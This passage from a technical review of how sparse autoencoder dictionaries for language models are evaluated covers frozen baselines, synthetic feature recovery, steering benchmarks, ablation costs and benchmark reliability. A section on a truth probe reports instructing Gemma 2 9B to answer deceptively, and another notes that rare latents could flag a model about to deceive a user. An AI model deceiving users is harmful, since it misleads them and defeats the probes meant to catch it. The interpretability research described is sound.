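where $r$ is the random starting direction and $w$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a true feature is probably almost perpendicular to $r$. If training moves $w$ towards that feature, the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it, roughly 30 times what chance would give. This version therefore had plenty of room to learn.

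The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they scored clearly worse on some measures. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. At the higher L0 values Korznikov and colleagues tried, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder and 0.63 for the frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had a readability score above 0.7.

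Detecting a concept with one latent was the least informative test. At one level of sparsity, the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The test uses only how strongly the latents activate, so random decoder directions need not lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues explain the frozen encoder's score by pointing out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

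More surprisingly, fixed random directions achieved about four-fifths of the ordinary editing score. A likely reason is that an edit can change many latents at once, so a combination of random directions can approximate one the model uses even if no single direction does. If so, a good editing score is stronger evidence of what a set of latents can do together than of whether any one of them is right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

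### Good reconstruction without the right directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity target.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every token, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

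The next test made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the true feature directions and the others found 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore didn't show which dictionary had found more of them.

Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary can thus miss most of the features and still cover a large share of those active on a typical token.

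Second, the test is hard. The earlier guarantee for recovering the active features from known directions requires a constant times $s \log(M/s)$ dimensions. With 20 of 3,200 features active, $s \log(M/s)$ is about 101, which already exceeds the 100 dimensions available. In the earlier GPT-2 small example, it was well below the number of dimensions. The failure rates may therefore be too pessimistic for real models, although TopK's success shows that the equally common directions could be found. However, the synthetic features were independent of one another, which should make them easier to find than features that occur together.

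A much cruder dictionary can also reconstruct activations well. In *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of short online posts, stefanhex sorted a model's activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Some of an SAE's explained variance could therefore come from clustering in the activations, whether or not the model builds those activations from sparse features.

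### Do more readable dictionaries steer better?

Steering tests a latent's decoder direction. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model generates text, and check whether the text moves towards the concept in the latent's label. In the steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction, and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

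Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's readability with its steering score. The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more readable one steers better about 65% of the time.

Sparsity explains part of even this modest relationship. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, the average correlation fell to 0.17, with an interval that included zero. It was strongest in the sparsest group:

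| Active latents per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

With just 15 SAEs in each group, only the first of these values is clearly different from zero. Noise in the scores also tends to weaken correlations, and Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that scores of this kind are noisier than researchers had assumed. These correlations are also across whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether the more readable latents *within* a dictionary steer better.

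Steering worked much better with latents chosen by their effect on the output than with all latents. Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping only the latents that greatly raised or lowered this confidence increased the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, and scores on the other two models also improved. Part of the gain may come from the selection procedure, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

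They also report that the link between readability and steering disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that correlation is with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score. The same absolute improvement is a smaller percentage gain for a dictionary that already steers well. If readable dictionaries start out slightly better, as the first result suggests, they could still be better after selection even though their percentage gains are no larger. The result is therefore weak evidence that readability doesn't matter among the most effective latents.

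### A reply from defenders of steering

SAEs could also steer badly because their labels are wrong, even if their directions are good. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each site and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B.

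For several sites, the steering scores were about equal to AxBench's score for LoRA, which adapts the model's weights. Asking the model to write about the topic still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered out latents with little predicted effect on the output, but dropping this filter made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only for how accurately they detected a topic usually also made the model write about it.

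This is the best evidence here that readable latents also affect what the model does, but the latents tested were a favourable selection. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents. The method kept a few dozen per site, and the researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each one. The simpler labels may also have helped, since prompting improved with them too, but this does not explain why the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the rating for including the concept. Topics may also be an easy case. Text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so the same direction could help the model both recognise the topic and predict baseball words. There is less reason to expect this of a latent that detects the end of a quotation or a step in an argument.

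### One latent, different effects

Steering with a fixed direction works best if a latent has much the same effect wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They removed one latent from an SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 different contexts and recorded how every logit changed. This gives a vector $\Delta_c$ for each context $c$. With $n$ contexts, the average agreement between the vectors is

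$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

A value near 1 means that removing the latent pushes the output in nearly the same direction every time. A low value could mean that the effects point both ways along one line, fall into a few groups, lie in a small subspace, or scatter widely, so the method tests for each pattern.

The change to the activation always lies along the latent's decoder direction, so any difference in the direction of the effects must come from how the later layers process the change in each context.

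Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on a latent's role. They call a latent *value-like* if it carries fixed information, such as the fact that a city is in France, and *pointer-like* if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. They expected removing a pointer-like latent to lower the logits of different words in different prompts, such as "apple" in one and "car" in another.

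Researchers searched three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for pointer-like latents, selecting those active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a sequence or looking up a label. They then tested whether the model relied on these latents by removing them. In one label task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected latents reduced accuracy more than removing the matched controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest drop was only 4.3 percentage points.

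Stable effects were nevertheless very rare. Only 3 of 239 pointer-like selections, some of which were the same latent chosen for different tasks, had effects in a single consistent direction, as did 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data. A larger share of value-like latents, 14% to 36% depending on the SAE, had effects within a small subspace, but most showed no clear pattern either.

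Even a perfect dictionary would contain latents with scattered effects, because a variable that the model uses for copying should affect different words in different prompts. Scattered effects are therefore not a sign of a bad latent. The method also gives every nonzero effect equal weight, so many tiny, erratic effects could make a latent look less consistent than it is when its effects are large. Averaging a pointer-like latent's logit changes over many prompts can cancel out most of its effect, but the average KL divergence or the drop in accuracy will still show it.

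### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

Probes also raise the question of whether information that can be read from a model's activations affects its output, and SAE latents offer a way to study this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that reads from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a statement is true. The researchers gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". On these prompts the probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

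Let $w$ be the probe's direction. Each latent's alignment with the probe is $|w \cdot d_i|$, which is how much the probe's reading changes per unit of the latent's strength. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents by this alignment and, separately, by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each latent. The top 200 latents in the two rankings had only 22 in common, although chance would give about 2.

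The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer changed. The random set is a control. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

| What they removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 latents that rank high on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
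| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1–6.8% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.7–0.8% | 0.00 |

The 16 most aligned latents reproduced about a third of the effect of removing the whole direction. Latents that ranked high on both lists reproduced two-thirds of it. The set in the second row, selected using each latent's typical strength as well as its alignment, reproduced nearly all of it.

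Activation strength matters because a latent contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's reading, so a closely aligned latent that is rarely active contributes little. Removing the aligned set changed the activation more than removing the doubly ranked set did (13.9% of its length against 5.7%), but it changed the output less (a KL divergence of 0.05 nats against 0.11). Inactivity therefore can't fully explain the aligned set's smaller effect on the output. Relative to the squared size of the change, the doubly ranked latents affected the output more than ten times as much. The aligned set evidently included large components that the probe reads but that the model's answer barely depends on.

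The results count against a particular shortcut, which is to compare a probe's weights with the decoder directions and assume that the closest matches are the important latents. They do not show that probes in general detect information the model doesn't use. Removing the whole probe direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, and the set of latents that most affected the probe's output also changed the most answers. Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the problem is the shortcut, but they tested only one SAE, at one layer of one model.

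It is also unclear what the effective latents represent. In a run with 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710. Removing the doubly ranked set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. The latents could represent the truth of a statement, as the probe suggests, or they could push the model towards the word "True".

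## Why the direct test is often left out

To test a dictionary direction directly, researchers remove its latent from activations where it is active, run the rest of the model, and check whether the loss rises more than it does after an equally large change in a control direction. They have run versions of this test mostly in separate studies rather than in the papers that introduce dictionaries.

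### What dictionary papers report

The table covers eight prominent papers and releases. One of them, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), is a suite of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models. The last two columns refer to tests of a dictionary in general and leave out case studies of a few selected latents.

| Work | Reconstruction error | Loss with the SAE inserted | Ablation of latents | Equally large control changes |
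|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's updates, April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braun and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | In small groups | No |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | – | – | No | No |
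| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Seven of the eight report the model's loss with the SAE inserted, so dictionary researchers generally check the model's output. The exception is *Qwen-Scope*, whose training section gives neither of the first two figures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* later measured reconstruction for six of Qwen-Scope's SAEs.

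Tests of single latents are rarer, and only Anthropic's updates compare changes to a single latent with equally large changes in other directions, in a preliminary experiment by Lindsey on a four-layer model. None of the eight sources compares its decoder directions with the gradient or curvature of the model's loss.

Gao and colleagues removed latents one at a time, but they measured how concentrated the effects were rather than how large they were. They recorded how every logit changed over 16 tokens and calculated the effective share of logits affected, which was 10% to 14% for latents and 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. This share doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes, so a latent with a tiny effect on the output can score the same as one with a large effect.

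Some studies of particular behaviours include matched controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that correct themselves while being steered. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random latents that were active about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, which was not significantly different from the original. This is good evidence about the chosen latents, but because the controls were also dictionary latents, the experiment doesn't show whether dictionary directions matter more than other directions.

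### Training is cheap because it leaves the model out

Once researchers have recorded a model's activations, they can train an SAE without running the model again. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Stored activations also let them retrain SAEs at different levels of sparsity.

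Training on the output loses most of this saving, because every step has to run the model's later layers forwards and backwards. It also needs whole texts, because later attention layers read other token positions. Ordinary SAE training can instead shuffle activations from many texts together. Braun and colleagues report that their output-based training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

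Compute requirements explain the choice of training objective better than they explain the lack of direct tests. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens but measured the rise in loss on only about 2 million.

Testing every latent separately takes more work. With 65,536 latents and 100 contexts of 128 tokens for each, a researcher has to run the later layers about 6.6 million times, on a total of 840 million tokens. For an SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the remaining layers and the output matrix have about 1.6 billion weights, and each weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token. The total is $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or roughly six hours on one A100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. Each control adds another six hours. Researchers can reuse recorded activations across the SAEs in a suite, but they have to repeat this test for each SAE.

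Six hours is practical for a paper about one dictionary but slow for a routine benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench to finish within one to two hours per SAE. Two of its tests use recorded activations to avoid "expensive model forward passes," so they cannot measure effects on the model's predictions.

### What gradients save and lose

The gradient estimates described earlier greatly reduce the compute the test needs. Anthropic's researchers point out that if the loss gradient is saved with each activation, multiplying it by the dictionary gives the slope of the loss for every latent. The gradient has as many entries as the activation, so saving both at the same precision doubles the storage.

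These gradient estimates can be accurate. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared them with predictions from probes, using SAEs on four language models. When ablating a latent changed the probability of the correct answer, the gradient correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probes. Many of the probes' failures came from latents that were active only at earlier tokens, because the probes read only the last token.

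In one example, chosen after the results were known, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent most strongly associated statistically with the task barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A single backward pass closely predicted both results.

Guo and colleagues also prove that observing ordinary text cannot, in general, replace an intervention. Two models could respond identically to every activation that occurs in the text but differently when someone pushes an activation in a direction along which it never varies, so no statistic computed from the text alone could distinguish them. Gradients can distinguish them because they describe how a model responds near each activation, including in directions that don't vary in the text.

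The main weakness of gradient estimates is that they become inaccurate for large changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations along a latent's direction by up to its maximum observed strength, the estimates nearly always had the right sign. At five times that maximum, most were wrong by more than half their size.

The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the intervention they are meant to predict. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between gradient estimates and the effects of exact activation patching, which replaces activations with ones from another run. The correlation was only 0.36 for setting latents to zero and 0.19, not clearly different from zero, for setting them to their means. A gradient method therefore needs checking against the specific intervention it is meant to predict.

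For their main result, Sarkar and Deka used such estimates to compare seven SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 16,384 to about a million latents, in around six hours on one GPU. The number of latents that were active reasonably often grew by a factor of 15.6, while the number whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35. They conclude that wider dictionaries mostly add latents with little influence on the output.

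Another explanation is that wider dictionaries split one important latent into several rarer ones, each of which falls below the threshold. Together, these rarer latents could still matter as much as the original. Sarkar and Deka attribute a temporary fall in the count at 65,536 latents to splitting. They used only 200 prompts, too few to measure the effects of very rare latents.

### No answer key and no agreed control

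Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so when a result is disappointing, it is hard to tell whether the dictionary has the wrong directions or the experiment has a fault. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an experimental fault of this kind in a toy model with known features. A latent can match a feature but point in the opposite direction. The first version of the steering test did not account for this and pushed one such latent the wrong way, where a ReLU hid the response, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

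The choice of control can also reverse a conclusion, as it did in the experiments on GPT-2 small. In an extreme example, Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained encoder with a random projection, and the number of latents above their threshold rose more than ninefold. They attribute this to the trained encoder keeping most latents switched off, which the random projection does not do. The higher count is therefore not evidence that a random encoder is better at finding important latents. A fair control has to match how often and how strongly latents are active.

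Even matched control groups can differ widely in their effects. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) removed groups of latents from a model that estimates the directions of neutrinos, and compared the damage with that from removing matched control groups. A minority of the control groups happened to carry a large part of the reconstruction, which made the average control effect much larger than the median. Comparing only with the average could make an ordinary group of latents look unusually harmless.

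Researchers who publish a direct test therefore have to defend their choice of control, whereas measuring the rise in loss when an SAE is inserted requires no control. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and the 2025 paper on the suite that succeeded theirs made much the same point.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting several checks together and comparing stability scores with those of random dictionaries. In some of its experiments with limited training, reconstruction seemed to stop improving while similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the level expected by chance.

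### Benchmarks reward other things

A paper that introduces a new type of SAE has to show that it beats older ones, and SAEBench is the standard way to do so. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench measures. Chanin repeated each measure on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and tested some of the measures on synthetic data with known features.

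The two measures that performed badly both ablate latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased classifier and checks whether ablating a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether ablating the latents for one category damages the probe for that category more than the probes for other categories. Both measure the effect on a probe rather than on the language model's own predictions.

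When the tests ablated 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. With 50 latents ablated, one SAE's TPP score averaged 0.094, but scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. For the synthetic data, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features. With 10 latents ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than this dictionary. With 500 latents ablated, dictionaries closer to the true features tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

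These results weaken some of the evidence from earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues' adapted language model raised the best SCR score by 0.078. Chanin estimates that the smallest reliable difference on one SAE is 0.031 with 10 latents ablated and 0.086 with 500. The gain falls between these values, so it may be real, but a single score is poor evidence that the dictionary is better.

The most reliable of the audit's six measures was a set of 113 classification tasks, which tests what researchers can read from latents and involves no intervention. Only the fact-editing test, which Korznikov and colleagues also used, changes the language model's own answers. Its overall score was very stable between runs, but it edits many latents at once, so it is weak evidence about any single latent.

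Squared error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, so researchers have a practical reason to keep using it, even if it measures the wrong thing. A new benchmark for effects on the output would need to separate SAEs about as clearly to influence which designs researchers choose. Passing Chanin's audit also doesn't show that a measure is right for real models, because their true features are unknown.

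Researchers generally know they are using proxies. In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic's team says its work on training SAEs focused on lowering the SAEs' training loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". The team was generally pleased with any change that consistently lowered that loss by at least 1%. Gao and colleagues likewise write that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the end goal.

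### When average loss is the wrong target

There is also a principled reason to distrust a ranking by average loss, because it understates the importance of rare latents. If a latent is active on one token in a million and ablating it raises the loss there by one nat, its average effect is a tenth that of a latent that is active on one token in ten and whose ablation raises the loss by 0.0001 nats each time. The rare latent could still matter more for safety, for instance if it is active only when the model is about to deceive a user.

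Ordinary test sets are also too small for such latents. In a sample of 2 million tokens, this one would be active about twice.

The argument counts against averaging over all tokens, not against ablation. If researchers average only over tokens where the latent is active, they find the full effect of one nat. The argument also doesn't favour squared error, which is averaged over tokens too. If the latent has a strength of 3 and a direction perpendicular to the others, leaving it out raises the average squared error by only 0.000009.

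Next-token loss also gives no extra weight to the words that matter most. Making a model choose "big" instead of "large" can raise the loss as much as making it leave out "not". For safety research, it would make sense to measure the behaviour of interest alongside the loss.

Other uses of dictionaries need no causal claim. *Qwen-Scope* uses latents to estimate how much benchmarks overlap. Of the latents active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% are also active on the harder MATH benchmark, while only 10% of MATH's latents are active on GSM8K. *Qwen-Scope* also builds a simple detector that labels a text toxic if any of a few selected latents is active. On English text, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.90. For these uses, the latents need to predict well on new data, whether or not the language model itself uses them.

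A paper that says a latent controls behaviour needs a causal test. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* steers Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, using latents selected by how often and how strongly they are active while a model refuses. Guo and colleagues found that selecting latents by similar statistics usually gave smaller effects than selecting them by gradients. Steering shows that pushing along the chosen direction works, but showing how specific the effect is requires a control push of the same length.

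### A test that a dictionary paper could run

A random sample of latents is enough to judge a dictionary as a whole. For an SAE with 65,536 latents in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, the test could go as follows. The times are estimates for one A100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed, and real code would probably be slower.

1. Choose 1,000 latents at random before looking at any results, with 250 from each of four frequency bands, so that the sample includes rare latents.
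2. Search 100 million tokens of new text for 100 contexts in which each latent is active. This is enough text for latents active about once in a million tokens, and takes about 30 minutes.
3. In each context, subtract the latent's contribution from the original activation and leave everything else in place, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Record the loss and the KL divergence on that token and later ones. Then repeat the run with the contribution doubled, to help separate the effect of losing information from the effect of moving the activation.
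4. Make changes of the same length, in both directions, along an isotropic direction, a covariance-matched direction and a random mixture of the latents active on that token. Together with step 3, this makes eight runs per context, or 800,000 in total, and takes about 45 minutes.
5. Ablate each latent again together with its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, in case they carry the same information. This takes about 5 minutes.
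6. Use gradients to estimate the effects of the other latents, and report how well the same method predicts the ablations in step 3. With 10 million tokens, this takes about 10 minutes.

The last step can't use the gradient of the KL divergence itself, which is zero at the unchanged activation. Researchers can instead sample a token $y$ from the model's own prediction and use the identity

$$d_i^{\mathsf T} G\, d_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[(d_i \cdot \nabla_h \log p(y))^2\right]$$

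Each sampled token gives a noisy estimate of the G-value for every latent, and averaging over many contexts reduces the noise. The earlier ablation formula then converts the G-value and the latent's strength into a predicted KL divergence.

The paper should then report the median effect in each frequency band next to the median for each control, along with how often the latents are active. If latents have a larger effect than the isotropic control but not the other controls, the dictionary may just have found directions along which activations vary a lot. If their effect is also larger than the covariance-matched control's, the model is more sensitive to them than variance alone would predict. A larger effect than the mixtures as well would be some evidence that single latents are better units than combinations of them. How large a difference counts should be decided in advance.

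The whole test takes about an hour and a half, which is within SAEBench's time limit. It would take roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations for a suite like *Gemma Scope*, which has 400 SAEs, many of them on a larger model. Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, or about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so the test would have added about 1% to that total.
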